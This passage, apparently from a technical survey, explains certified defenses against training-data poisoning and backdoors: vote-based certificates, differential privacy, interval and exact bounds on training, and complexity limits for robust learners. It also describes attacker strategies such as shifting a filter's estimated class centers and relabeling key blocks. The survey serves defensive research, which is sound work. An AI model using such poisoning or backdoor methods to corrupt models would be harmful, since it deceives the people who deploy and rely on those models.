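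Total variation is the easiest divergence to work with, but it does not always give the largest radius. Hockey-stick divergences give the best certificate derivable from the vote shares alone, provided the defender can calculate these divergences exactly. Rose and Oprea use them to reproduce the bagging certificate for replacements, the BagFlip certificate, and the RAB certificate under RAB's own limit on total distance. They also obtain the tightest possible certificate for label noise, but have to train many models to estimate the votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula for classifiers based on linear regression avoids training many models but gives a looser certificate.

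Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. When there was no attack, plain bagging always had the highest accuracy, because noise makes learning harder. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, limiting each change to a distance of 1 gave a substantially larger certified radius than plain bagging. With a limit of 2, the advantage almost disappeared. A distance of 1 is enough to turn a single pixel from black to white, or to change all 784 pixels by about 4% of their range.

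They also compared their method with RAB on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, for an attacker who could move each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of 1 but could not change labels. RAB had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5% poison, while their method certified more than 45% of test images at 2% poison, or about 260 of the 13,007 training images. However, a model that always answered "1" would certify about half the test images against any amount of poison.

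When Rose and Oprea did allow false labels, label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. In distinguishing 1s from 7s, strong noise on both features and labels gave certified radii of up to 3.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea suggest that label noise is so harmful because each example has many features but only one label.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset. It requires the result of a computation to depend very little on any single record, which also limits what an attacker can achieve by changing a few records. A randomized training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible results,

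P(result in B, given S′) ≤ e^ε · P(result in B, given S) + δ.

Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, and smaller values mean that one example has less influence.

Let B contain all models that give a certain photograph a label other than "truck", and suppose that clean training produces such a model with probability p. Changing one example raises this probability to at most e^ε · p + δ. An attacker who changes r examples can do so one at a time, so the defender can apply the inequality r times. This argument is known as group privacy, and it gives a limit of

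e^(rε) · p + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((r−1)ε)).

For p = 1%, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.00001, the limit is 49.5% after 13 changes and 67% after 14, so most models still answer "truck" after 13 changes.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this property in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) to bound a private learner's expected accuracy after an attack. If we average the inequality over test inputs, an expected error of 4% can rise to at most 18% after five changes and 80% after ten. The bound grows exponentially with the number of changes, so it soon becomes useless. Jia and colleagues tested it on the 1s and 7s with the same privacy parameters. With 50 poisoned examples, the bound certified an accuracy of zero, while bagging certified 96.95%.

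Private training also lowers accuracy. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every training step. In Liu and colleagues' tests on STL10 with ε = 1, a network trained privately from scratch was only 14.2% accurate, but a classifier trained privately on CLIP features reached 95.6%. Even so, group privacy with ε = 1 protects a prediction with 99% support against only three changed examples.

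Much of this weakness comes from describing the algorithm with a single (ε, δ) pair. A privacy profile instead gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Suppose training adds Gaussian noise to the model's parameters, and changing one example moves them by at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. With δ = 0.00001, ε is about 0.34, and group privacy certifies a two-label prediction with 99% support against 11 changes. But r changes can move the parameters by at most 0.1r standard deviations, and support can't fall from 99% to 50% unless the shift reaches about 2.33 standard deviations. The full profile for r changes therefore certifies the same prediction against 23 changes.

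Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, turn privacy profiles into certificates. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the winner's vote share, p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, and δ(ε) the profile for the whole permitted attack. The prediction is safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

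The first term is a lower bound on the winner's share after the attack. The second is a lower bound on the share of votes that do not go to the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead.

The defender can calculate separate profiles for the randomness in training and the noise on the test input, then combine them numerically to certify DP-SGD against poison and a trigger together. Saxena and colleagues also get stronger guarantees by treating each combination of additions and deletions separately. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their certificates for DP-SGD were better than those from earlier work on single predictions.

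### Random sampling compared with a fixed split

Suppose each model trains on 200 of the 50,000 images, and "truck" leads "car" by 48% to 32%. If the images are split into 250 separate parts, this is the 120 to 80 vote from the previous section. The table compares the radius for that vote with the radius bagging would give if the defender knew the exact vote shares.

| Attack | Fixed split | Bagging, exact vote shares |
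|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 20 | 37 |
| Deletions only | 20 | 43 |
| Replacements | 10 | 20 |

Bagging does better against replacements because one replacement can affect two parts of the fixed split when a hash assigns the images. A defender who needs to defend only against replacements could instead assign images by their position in the list, which would raise the fixed split's radius to 20.

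Bagging loses much of its advantage when the defender has to estimate the votes. With 10,000 models and the 0.1% error probability for the whole test set, the radius for replacements falls from 20 to 13. With 1,000 models, the bounds overlap and the defender has to abstain. The fixed split needs only 250 models, and its certificate holds with certainty because the defender counts the votes exactly.

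The published results for MNIST are close. Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% accuracy against 100 replacements, additions or deletions, using 1,000 models trained on 100 images each. Deep Partition Aggregation reached 92.1% against 100 additions or deletions, which covers only 50 replacements. The two methods used different networks and sample sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random sampling.

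Training on random samples takes more computation than training on a fixed split. The fixed split uses each image to train one model, while 10,000 samples of 200 contain two million images, or 40 times the dataset. Methods that add noise without sampling take far more computation, because every model trains on all 50,000 images. A defender who needs only a guarantee about expected accuracy can avoid this by training a single model with a private learner, but certifying individual predictions requires estimating vote shares from many private models.

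A defender can also keep the fixed split and add noise only to the test input, as Saxena and colleagues do. They train one model per part and reuse these models for every prediction. If the attacker can affect r of N parts, and the largest permitted trigger changes the distribution of the noisy test input by a total variation distance of at most T, then

τ = r/N + (1 − r/N)T.

With 250 parts, five of them poisoned, and a trigger of size σ/4, T is about 0.10 and the required gap is 0.235. The poisoned images may have any content and any label, since only the trigger has to be small. The certificate again has a small probability of error, because the defender estimates the vote shares from random noisy copies of the test input.

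## Certifying the training procedure itself

The voting methods replace the defender's model with many models. A defender who wants to keep a single model can instead calculate how much the poison could change the outcome of training. The proof has to follow the learner's calculations, so it applies only to that kind of learner.

### Bounding the harm that passes a filter

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a defender who deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker can add examples but not change existing ones. The paper bounds the damage that poisoned examples can do even when the filter misses them.

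The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which minimizes the hinge loss. For an example with label y = 1 or −1, this is

max(0, 1 − y · score).

Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average loss is an upper limit on the error rate.

Let L(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the clean examples, and let q be the number of poisoned examples for each clean one. The attacker chooses the poison and the learner then fits the model, so the worst total loss is

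M = max over accepted poison of min over θ of [L(θ) + q · (average loss on the poison)].

Searching through all possible sets of poison is impractical. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore reverse the order, so that the learner picks θ first and the attacker responds. This can only help the attacker, and it makes the attacker's choice simple. Against a fixed model, the best attack puts all the poison at the single accepted point with the highest loss, so

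M ≤ min over θ of [L(θ) + q · (highest loss of any accepted example)].

Any θ gives a valid upper bound on M. If some model has a clean loss of 0.02 and no accepted example has a loss above 0.15, then for q = 30% the total is at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.065, so the error rate is at most 6.5%.

To find a good θ, the algorithm repeatedly looks for the worst accepted point and adjusts the model to fit it better. The points it finds form an actual attack, whose loss is a lower bound on M. For a fixed filter and a convex loss, the two bounds approach each other as the number of poisoned points grows.

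Even a precise calculation of M gives only an approximate upper bound on the error that users would see. The bound assumes that the clean training loss is close to the loss on new data and that the clean examples the filter deletes have little effect on the model.

### Fixed filters and filters the attacker can move

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true center of each class. The filter deleted examples that were too far from the center of their class or too far out along the line between the two centers. On MNIST's 1s and 7s, they certified an error of at most 7% after the attacker added 30% poison, or about 3,900 images. No attack they ran raised the error above 4%. For 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, the certified limit was 10%.

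The same kind of filter did badly on IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labeled as positive or negative. Adding 750 poisoned reviews raised test error from 12% to 23%. The classifier used 89,527 words as features, most of them irrelevant to the label. These features give the attacker many directions in which to place poison, while the centers of the two classes remain close together.

A real defender doesn't know the true centers and has to estimate them from the suspect data. The attacker can exploit this by placing nearly all the poison at one spot. That moves the estimated center of the class and rotates the line between the centers, so the filter accepts a spot it would otherwise have rejected. On the 1s and 7s, this attack raised the error from 1% to 40% with 30% poison. With at most 5% poison, the bound on the average loss was still only 0.12, but the upper and lower bounds may not match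 for this kind of filter.

The calculation starts from clean examples, so it is useful for testing a filter on a trusted dataset before deployment. Someone who holds only a suspect training set cannot use it to certify their model. It also bounds only the average loss, so the model could still contain a backdoor. The upper bound requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

### Following every reachable parameter

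Neural network training is a sequence of arithmetic steps, and a defender can track the possible effect of poison through each one, even when the loss is not convex. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* introduced this approach in 2024, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, and this range contains every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted poisoning.

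Both limits start at the parameter's initial value. At each update, the method

1. calculates the range of every example's gradient over all parameter values within the limits,
2. widens the range of the average gradient by the most that n poisoned examples could add, and
3. subtracts the learning rate times the highest possible gradient from the lower limit, and the learning rate times the lowest possible gradient from the upper limit.

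Suppose a model has one parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. It trains on 100 numbers with an average of 1, using the squared error (θ − y)², a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0. The attacker may change five of the numbers by at most 1 each. The gradient for each example is 2(θ − y), so the attacker can change the average gradient by at most 2 × 5/100 = 0.1.

On clean data the first gradient is −2, and θ moves to 0.2. With poison the gradient is between −2.1 and −1.9, so θ is between 0.19 and 0.21. At the second update, the lowest possible gradient is 2(0.19 − 1) − 0.1 = −1.72 and the highest is 2(0.21 − 1) + 0.1 = −1.48. The new limits are

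0.19 + 0.148 = 0.338 and 0.21 + 0.172 = 0.382.

The table shows what happens if training continues.

| Updates | θ on clean data | Calculated limits | Values the attacker can actually reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.63 to 1.15 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.99 | −0.88 to 2.86 | 0.94 to 1.04 |

At each update, the width of the calculated interval is multiplied by 1.2 and then increased by 0.02. The width of the true range is multiplied by 0.8 and then increased by 0.02, and it never exceeds 0.1. The two differ because step 3 combines the lowest θ with the highest gradient, when in fact a high θ always comes with a high gradient, which pulls it back toward the average. The method can prove that θ is above 0.5 after 10 updates but not after 20, although the claim is true in both cases.

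Networks with many parameters add another source of error. For each parameter, the method assumes that the attacker poisoned the n examples that affect it most. These may be different examples for different parameters, in which case no real attack could produce all the extremes at once. Sosnin and colleagues can tighten the limits with more computationally intensive optimization at each step.

To certify a prediction, the defender checks that the winning label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest possible score. The certificate applies to one training run, with fixed starting values and example order. It can cover examples with arbitrary content only if the learner also clips each component of every example's gradient to between −κ and κ. Replacing n examples then removes their original contributions to the summed gradient and adds at most nκ to any component.

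### What the intervals have certified

The 2024 experiments used fairly small networks or retrained only the last layers of larger ones. In one test, a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units predicted household electricity use. Each update used a batch of 10,000 examples, and the researchers bounded the network's error when an attacker could change the features of 100 examples by up to 0.01 each.

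Another network classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. The researchers first trained it without one rare abnormality, then retrained its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that abnormality. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. If the attacker could instead alter pixels by more than 0.02, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the original network's at about 500 altered scans. In a third test, the researchers bounded the steering angles that a driving network could output with 300 labels altered, each by at most 0.01.

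The proof allows the attacker n poisoned examples in every batch, but the total it covers for the whole dataset is still only n, because all the poison could land in one batch. A defender who knows that the poison is spread randomly over the batches can justify a larger total, with a small probability of error.

The calculation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the limits widen quickly in deep networks, after many updates, and with more than two labels. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. In the comparison on MNIST with changed labels, Deep Partition Aggregation did at least as well at every budget, though it had to train 3,000 models.

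### Searching for the exact worst case

An interval certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius. If it certifies a prediction against 20 changes, the prediction might survive 200. Proving that a radius r is exact requires showing both that no attack with r changes alters the prediction and that some attack with r + 1 changes does.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) obtains both by writing the whole training run as one optimization problem. Yes-or-no variables record which examples the attacker changes, and other variables represent the parameters after each update. The problem keeps the connections between updates, so it avoids the false combinations in the interval method.

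While it runs, the solver tracks the damage from the best attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage from any attack. When the two are equal, they give the exact worst-case damage. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid guarantee, but it may overstate the worst-case damage.

This exactness limits the method's scale. All the experiments trained linear models on between 80 and 320 examples. For a regression on data from 320 diabetes patients, the solver found the provably worst way to change 50 labels, which made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On 100 points from two interlocking half-moons, it could prove the worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels were changed. Still, earlier methods based on relaxations gave a certified accuracy of 0% in the settings tested. The exact certificate also depends on a fixed starting point and a fixed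 order of examples.

### Replacing a wide network with its kernel

Changes to labels are easier to analyze in very wide networks. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one input affects a network's score for another. For inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = average of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how the network's score for x would change with each parameter, and the average runs over random starting values. In the limit of infinite width, training the network gives the same predictions as a standard method that uses only this kernel. Depending on the loss, that method is an SVM or kernel regression.

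Kernel regression shows why this helps. With labels of 1 and −1, the score of a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the images. Suppose the score is 0.25, and the three largest contributions from training labels are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. Reversing a label subtracts twice its contribution. The best attack with two changes lowers the score to 0.25 − 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.03, and a third change lowers it to −0.05, so the exact radius is 2.

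In an SVM, changing a label also changes the weights of the other examples, so the defender has to search over combinations of labels. LabelCert (Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixed-integer linear program. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call it the first exact certificate for neural networks against poisoning, but note that it works only for a few hundred labeled examples. Rose and Oprea describe related work by Gosch and colleagues (2026), which also combines this kernel with linear programming. Together, the two lines of work cover poisoning, backdoors and changed labels, for graph neural networks and SVMs.

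ScaLabelCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, reduces the calculation to polynomial time under certain conditions and adds a version for kernel regression. This makes exact certificates against changed labels practical for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The kernel matrix still grows with the square of the number of examples, so it has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images.

"Exact" here applies only to a network of infinite width. A real network may change its prediction after fewer label changes than the kernel does, so the kernel's radius is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the network's. The defender can remove this gap by predicting with the kernel method itself.

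### What each vote costs to change

Exact certificates can also strengthen the guarantee for a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, because the defender no longer has to assume that one changed training label can change a model's vote. In Mohgaonkar and colleagues' EnsembleCert, the defender first calculates the fewest training-label changes that would make each model vote for each possible label.

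In the vote of 120 for "truck" and 80 for "car", with "truck" winning ties, the attacker has to move 21 votes. Suppose that 15 of the "truck" models would each switch after one changed label, and the others would each need five. The smallest successful attack changes 15 labels to move the first 15 votes and 6 × 5 = 30 labels to move the other six. The total is 45 changes, so the radius rises from 20 to 44.

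In general, the defender has to find the least poisoning that could change the votes enough to make some rival win. Trying every combination of votes would take exponential time, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the defender only has to calculate how much poisoning each rival needs to overtake the current winner. This is enough because if a third label ended up ahead of both, an attack in favor of that label would need no more poisoning, and the defender checks that label too. The time to check each rival grows with the square of the number of models.

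With this extra knowledge, 10 parts gave a median radius on CIFAR-10 up to 26.5% larger than 1,000 parts did with the vote gap alone. The knowledge helps most when there are few parts, because each model then learns from thousands of labels and a single change is less likely to affect its vote. Using fewer parts also means the defender has far fewer models to train.

The main experiments use infinitely wide networks in kernel form and assume that the attacker cannot alter the images. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues can instead use the interval method to compute a lower bound on the amount of poisoning needed to change each vote. The radius for the whole vote is then also a lower bound.

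## Which guarantees a polynomial-time learner can reach

Computing time limits exact certificates to small training sets and also limits guarantees on average error. The optimal error rates are for a learner with enough time to search the whole hypothesis class for a good fit. Blanc and colleagues note that this brute-force search reaches an error of order η for every PAC-learnable class, under both malicious and nasty noise.

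For most classes the search is impractical. Halfspaces, for example, divide the inputs by a flat boundary, such as a line in the plane. Lines can label 50,000 points in the plane in about 2.5 billion ways, few enough for a computer to check. With 100 features per example, halfspaces can label the same number of points in about 10^312 ways, which is far too many. If some halfspace fits every example, linear programming finds one quickly without this search, because each example only adds a linear condition on the weights. If poison rules out a perfect fit, the learner has to choose which examples to misclassify, and finding the halfspace with the fewest errors (ERM) is NP-hard in the worst case.

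An algorithm is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of other relevant quantities, such as 1/ε. An efficient learner may have to accept a larger error, tolerate less poison or assume more about the data.

### When the learner must work for every distribution

An efficient learner that withstands malicious noise might fail against a nasty attacker, who chooses which clean examples to remove. Blanc and colleagues proved that the difference is small if the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs. If an efficient learner keeps its error at ε under malicious noise at rate η, then some efficient learner has an error of about

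ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate.

The fire engine example shows where this formula comes from. Suppose a nasty attacker removes all 400 fire engines and 100 other images, and replaces them with 500 false ones. The remaining 49,500 images look like a clean sample from a source without fire engines, and the 500 false ones look like malicious noise. A learner that works for every source also works for this one, so it is wrong on at most a share ε of what remains, plus at worst everything the attacker removed. For ε = 1.01% and η = 1%, the total is 2%, which is the optimum for deterministic models. Blanc later proved that no general conversion can avoid the extra η, even with randomized models.

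The full proof also has to handle a nasty attacker, who sees the sample before choosing the poison, and it needs a way to make an unreliable learner reliable. With clean data, a learner that succeeds half the time can train on ten separate pieces of the data and keep the model that does best on an eleventh. A nasty attacker can coordinate the poison across all eleven pieces, so the ten runs may fail together and a bad model may score best on the eleventh piece. Blanc and colleagues prove that this standard procedure can fail and give a more careful one that works.

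The theorem extends older results on malicious noise to nasty noise. For example, Kearns and Li showed how to convert any efficient learner that needs m clean examples into one that withstands malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. For m = 1,000, that is about 0.7%, before constant factors. At this rate, about one in every thousand random samples of 1,000 examples contains no poison, so a learner that trains on several thousand such samples will probably train on at least one clean sample. By the theorem, efficient learners can reach the same order of tolerance against nasty noise.

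### A key that only nasty noise can hide

The argument about fire engines fails if the learner works for only one distribution, because the images that remain after the removal no longer follow it. For such learners, Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap between the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, they construct a class and a rate η such that an efficient learner withstands malicious noise at rate η, but none withstands nasty noise at rate η/r. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

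Every function in the class has a secret key, and the inputs are divided into a value side and a key side. On the value side, a pseudorandom function computes the labels from the key. Anyone with the key can compute these labels, but to an efficient algorithm without it they look like coin tosses. On the key side, the labels give the bits of a codeword, a long string from which the learner can work out the key. Each bit has its own block of inputs, all labeled with that bit.

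The learner knows the distribution, so it knows roughly how many clean examples should survive in each block under malicious noise. The attacker cannot choose which clean examples are removed and can only add examples with the opposite label. If this makes both labels common enough to be genuine, the learner marks that block's bit as unknown. The code lets the learner narrow the codeword down to a short list even if many bits are unknown. The learner then works out the possible keys for each codeword on the list and keeps the key that best fits the training labels.

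A nasty attacker can change a bit by relabeling its whole block, which avoids leaving both labels there. The class uses only codewords with very few 1s, so the attacker can relabel every example in the blocks for those bits as 0. Every label on the key side is then 0, whatever the key was, and an efficient learner can do no better than guess on the value side. A learner with unlimited time could still find the key by trying every key on the value side.

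With the proof's parameters for r = 1, the efficient learner withstands 1.8% malicious noise with an error of about 7%, while the attack needs only 0.39% nasty noise. About half the inputs are on the value side, so guessing there gives an overall error of about 25%. Blanc and colleagues also state that no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy, but this stronger limit would require a smaller key side and lower noise rates than their proof uses.

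The rates also fall quickly as the gap grows. For r = 5, the proof sets the nasty rate at 2^−40, or about one example in a trillion, far less than one poisoned image in 50,000. The theorem rules out a general conversion from malicious to nasty noise for a fixed distribution, but it does not show a large gap for any practical task. Blanc and colleagues call their class artificial and leave open whether a natural class has such a gap.

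### Learners that ignore contradictions

The learner in this construction uses contradictory labels to identify which bits the attacker has touched. Many learners don't use this evidence. By Blanc and colleagues' definition, a learner ignores contradictory examples if adding an input twice, once with each label, never changes its output. Learners that rely only on correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs have this property, because the two examples contribute opposite amounts to every correlation.

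For these learners, the gap between malicious and nasty noise is at most a factor of two. Suppose a nasty attacker replaces 500 images. A malicious attacker can produce the same result by adding 1,000 images. Half are mislabeled copies of the images the nasty attacker removed, and each copy cancels its original. The other half are the false images the nasty attacker put in their place. A learner of this kind that withstands 1,000 malicious images can therefore be converted into one that withstands just under 500 nasty replacements, with nearly the same error. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on the factor of two.

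### Filtering with polynomials

Efficient learners for natural classes often replace the true function with a polynomial. The two labels are +1 and −1. A polynomial p approximates the true function f if the average of (p − f)² on clean data is small. The learner finds the polynomial of a given degree that best fits the labels and uses its sign as the prediction. This avoids searching through the hypothesis class, but the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree. With 100 features, a polynomial of degree 2 has 5,151 coefficients and one of degree 4 has 4.6 million.

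This works well if the attacker changes only labels. An attacker who also chooses inputs can place one far outside the clean data, where even the right polynomial may be enormous. If its value there is 10 million, that one example among 50,000 adds 200 to the polynomial's average error, and the learner will choose a different polynomial.

The iterative polynomial filter that Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2025 solves this problem in three steps:

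1. Look for a low-degree polynomial that is close to zero on average under the clean distribution but has a large average on the suspect data.
2. Find a threshold that the polynomial exceeds much more often on the suspect data than it would on clean data.
3. Delete the examples beyond the threshold, and repeat until no such polynomial is left.

If the learner deletes examples above a threshold only when the suspect data exceeds that threshold at least twice as often as clean data would, at least half of the deleted examples are poisoned, apart from sampling error.

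The poisoned examples that remain can do little harm. Since f is always +1 or −1, the square of the right polynomial p is about 1 on clean data, so p² − 1 is one of the polynomials that the filter checks. An example with p = 10 adds 99 to the sum of p² − 1, but at most 11 to the sum of the errors |p − y|, where y is the example's label. Once the filter has made the sum of p² − 1 small, examples with very large values of p can hardly affect the sum of the errors, which is how the learner reaches its error of 2η + ε.

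Low-degree approximation protects against more than false labels, although according to Klivans and colleagues, researchers had widely believed otherwise. Learning intersections of k halfspaces this way, with Gaussian inputs and an excess error of 0.1, takes d^O(log k) time, where d is the number of features. This matches the best known time for label noise alone.

### When most of the data may be poisoned

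The filter can also handle what Klivans and colleagues call heavy contamination, in which the attacker removes no examples but may add more than there are clean ones. Suppose the attacker adds 50,000 images to 50,000 clean ones, and the best function in the class mislabels 4,000 of the 100,000. Those mistakes could all be on clean images, so the learner's error bound is 4,000/50,000, or 8%, plus ε. In general, no learner can guarantee less than half of that. The bound is only useful if some function in the class also fits most of the added examples, so it does not help against an attacker who mislabels all 50,000.

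Heavy contamination also requires a stronger kind of polynomial approximation. An ordinary approximation may be very inaccurate on inputs that are rare in clean data, and the attacker can put most of the added examples there. The filter therefore needs a pair of sandwiching polynomials, one never above the true function and the other never below it, with a small average gap between them on clean data.

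For intersections of k halfspaces, this raises the running time from d^O(log k) to d^O(k⁶) when up to half of the data are poisoned. No efficient method exists for some classes, such as monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. With bounded contamination, a learner for monotone functions of d bits needs about 2^√d steps, or roughly 1,000 for d = 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent. With heavy contamination, every learner needs exponentially many examples in d.

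### Reaching an error of η

In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues showed how to lower the error from 2η to η + ε, the optimum for randomized models on a known distribution. Blanc had found a learner with this error but no fast way to run it.

One version of the new algorithm uses an ERM oracle, which means that the analysis treats each run of ERM as a single step and ignores how long it takes. The learner keeps a weighted mixture of functions from the class. In each round, it

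1. uses a majority vote of functions drawn from the mixture as the current model,
2. assigns labels and weights to the suspect examples and to a separate sample of clean, unlabeled inputs, and
3. runs ERM on the weighted data and adds the resulting function to the mixture.

The labels and weights direct ERM toward candidates for which the recent models' error has been above the allowed limit. As with Blanc's learner, the limit for each candidate is the corruption the data would imply if that candidate were true. The final model picks one round at random for each prediction and uses that round's vote. A theorem from online optimization guarantees that, averaged over enough rounds, the error exceeds the implied corruption by at most a small amount for every candidate, including the true function.

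The clean inputs again let the learner detect when an attacker has removed examples. For a class of VC dimension 100 and an excess error ε of 10%, the theorem requires on the order of 10,000 suspect examples and three million clean inputs. The algorithm runs in polynomial time given an ERM oracle, but it calls the oracle (300/ε)⁴ times, which here means 81 trillion calls, too many to run in practice.

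A second version needs no oracle. It replaces the functions in the mixture with polynomials, adjusts their coefficients by gradient ascent, and filters the data again in each round with weights that depend on the current model. Apart from a small initial loss, the filter removes no more clean examples than poisoned ones, so repeating it many times does not use up the clean data. This version requires that low-degree polynomials approximate the class well and rarely take values far above their average on clean data. Gaussian inputs and uniformly random bit strings meet the second condition.

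For halfspaces on either distribution, the running time is about d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With d = 100 features and ε = 10%, that is about 10^200 steps. Learning decision trees, which classify an input by testing one feature at a time, takes much less time. On uniformly random bits, learning a tree of size s takes d^O(log(s/ε)) steps, or about 10^14 for s = 100 and the same d and ε, ignoring the constant in the exponent.

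Klivans and colleagues also cover classes that meet a weaker condition, in which the polynomials are close to the true function only in average absolute difference. For random bits, this extension relies on a mathematical result that OpenAI released in 2026 and that Klivans and colleagues have not verified.

### Giving up accuracy for speed

A defender who accepts a larger error can learn halfspaces much faster. For Gaussian and similar continuous distributions, learners that run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε already existed. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first such learner for uniformly random bits. Its error under nasty noise is at most a fixed power of η, plus ε.

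The proof uses the fact that a halfspace on random bits nearly always takes one of two forms. Either a few features almost decide the label, or the weights on all but a few important features are similar in size and their combined effect is close to Gaussian noise. In both cases, the learner can find the few important weights from a sample so small that it probably contains no poison.

The guaranteed error is large. In the version for false labels, it is of the order of the noise rate to the power 1/25. At a noise rate of 1% this is 83%, which is worse than guessing, and an error of 10% would require a noise rate of 10^−25. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the constant 25 may be improvable.

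There is good evidence that no learner can be this fast and also reach the optimal error on random bits. Even moderately reducing the exponent 1/ε² would give a faster algorithm for learning parities with noise, which researchers have long considered hard. In that problem, each label indicates whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong.

### Algorithms that see only averages

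Another kind of lower bound needs no unproven assumption but applies only to algorithms that access the data through statistical queries. A statistical query returns the average of some function over the data distribution, to within a stated tolerance. Algorithms can use these queries to estimate means, variances, correlations and average gradients, so these lower bounds cover the filters and most other methods of robust statistics. They specify how many queries an algorithm needs and how precise the answers must be.

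With unlimited time, for example, a defender can estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution to an error of order η, while the filter for the mean only reaches order η√(log(1/η)). In 2017, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that a statistical-query algorithm can get the error below η√(log(1/η)) by a factor M only if the number of queries or their precision grows as a power of the dimension, with an exponent that increases with M.

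In their construction, the attacker shifts the mean in one secret direction and then alters a share η of the data to hide the shift. Along that direction, the mean, the variance and several higher moments match those of an unshifted Gaussian. In every perpendicular direction, the data are Gaussian. In high dimensions, almost every direction an algorithm might try is nearly perpendicular to the secret one, so imprecise averages reveal almost nothing about the shift. Changing a share η of the data at a distance t from the center moves the mean by about ηt, so changes farther out can cancel a larger shift. A clean Gaussian has about a share η of its points at distances of order √(log(1/η)), so the attacker can make changes there, still match the higher moments, and hide a shift of order η√(log(1/η)). For η = 1%, √(log(1/η)) is about 2.1, so the defender loses roughly a factor of two compared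 with an error of order η, before constant factors.

For classification, the known bounds of this type cover only false labels. On Gaussian or uniformly random inputs, the polynomial degree ℓ needed to approximate a class determines how hard the class is for statistical-query algorithms to learn. Klivans and colleagues combined these bounds with their 2026 algorithm and concluded that if such algorithms can learn a reasonable class efficiently with false labels, an efficient learner also exists for nasty noise. But the exponent of the running time may rise from about ℓ to about ℓ²/ε⁴. For ℓ = 4 and ε = 10%, that is an increase from about 4 to about 160,000.

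A statistical-query bound does not rule out every fast algorithm. Parities without noise are the standard counterexample. They are hard to learn from imprecise averages, but Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations, quickly finds the secret subset from individual examples. A single wrong label can ruin that calculation, so the method is unlikely to work on poisoned data.

### Deep networks

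The cryptographic bounds have little bearing on deep networks in practice. A moderately large network can compute a pseudorandom function, so if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every such network, even from clean data. Networks still learn to classify photographs, so photographs must be much easier than the worst case. A defender therefore cannot use the bounds to determine how much poison a photograph classifier can withstand.

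Statistical-query bounds are more relevant, because a gradient averaged over a large batch is an approximate answer to a query. But small-batch training also responds to individual examples, so the bounds do not strictly apply to it. They do apply to a defender who filters a network's features using robust mean estimates, but they weaken that defender's guarantee only by the small factor in the Gaussian example.

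The positive results do not extend to deep networks either. Gradient descent often fits a training set perfectly, but no theorem guarantees that it finds the best fit to the conflicting, weighted labels that the oracle-based learner produces. Even with a perfect oracle, a network with a VC dimension of 50,000 would need on the order of five million suspect examples and 1.5 billion clean inputs for an excess error of 10%. Certificates based on voting avoid both problems because they hold for whatever models training produces.

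## Recognizing a trigger when the model may have been altered in any way

Suppose a bank pays a contractor for a model that approves or rejects loans. The contractor can write the model's weights directly, so a limit on poisoned training examples no longer limits what the bank might receive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) works out what the bank can still guarantee. The defender in this paper only has to decide whether one given input is the trigger, not whether the model contains a backdoor, which can be infeasible to determine even for someone who has the weights.

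### The game

Each function in the game assigns one of two labels to every string of n bits. The attacker knows the defender's method. The game then runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
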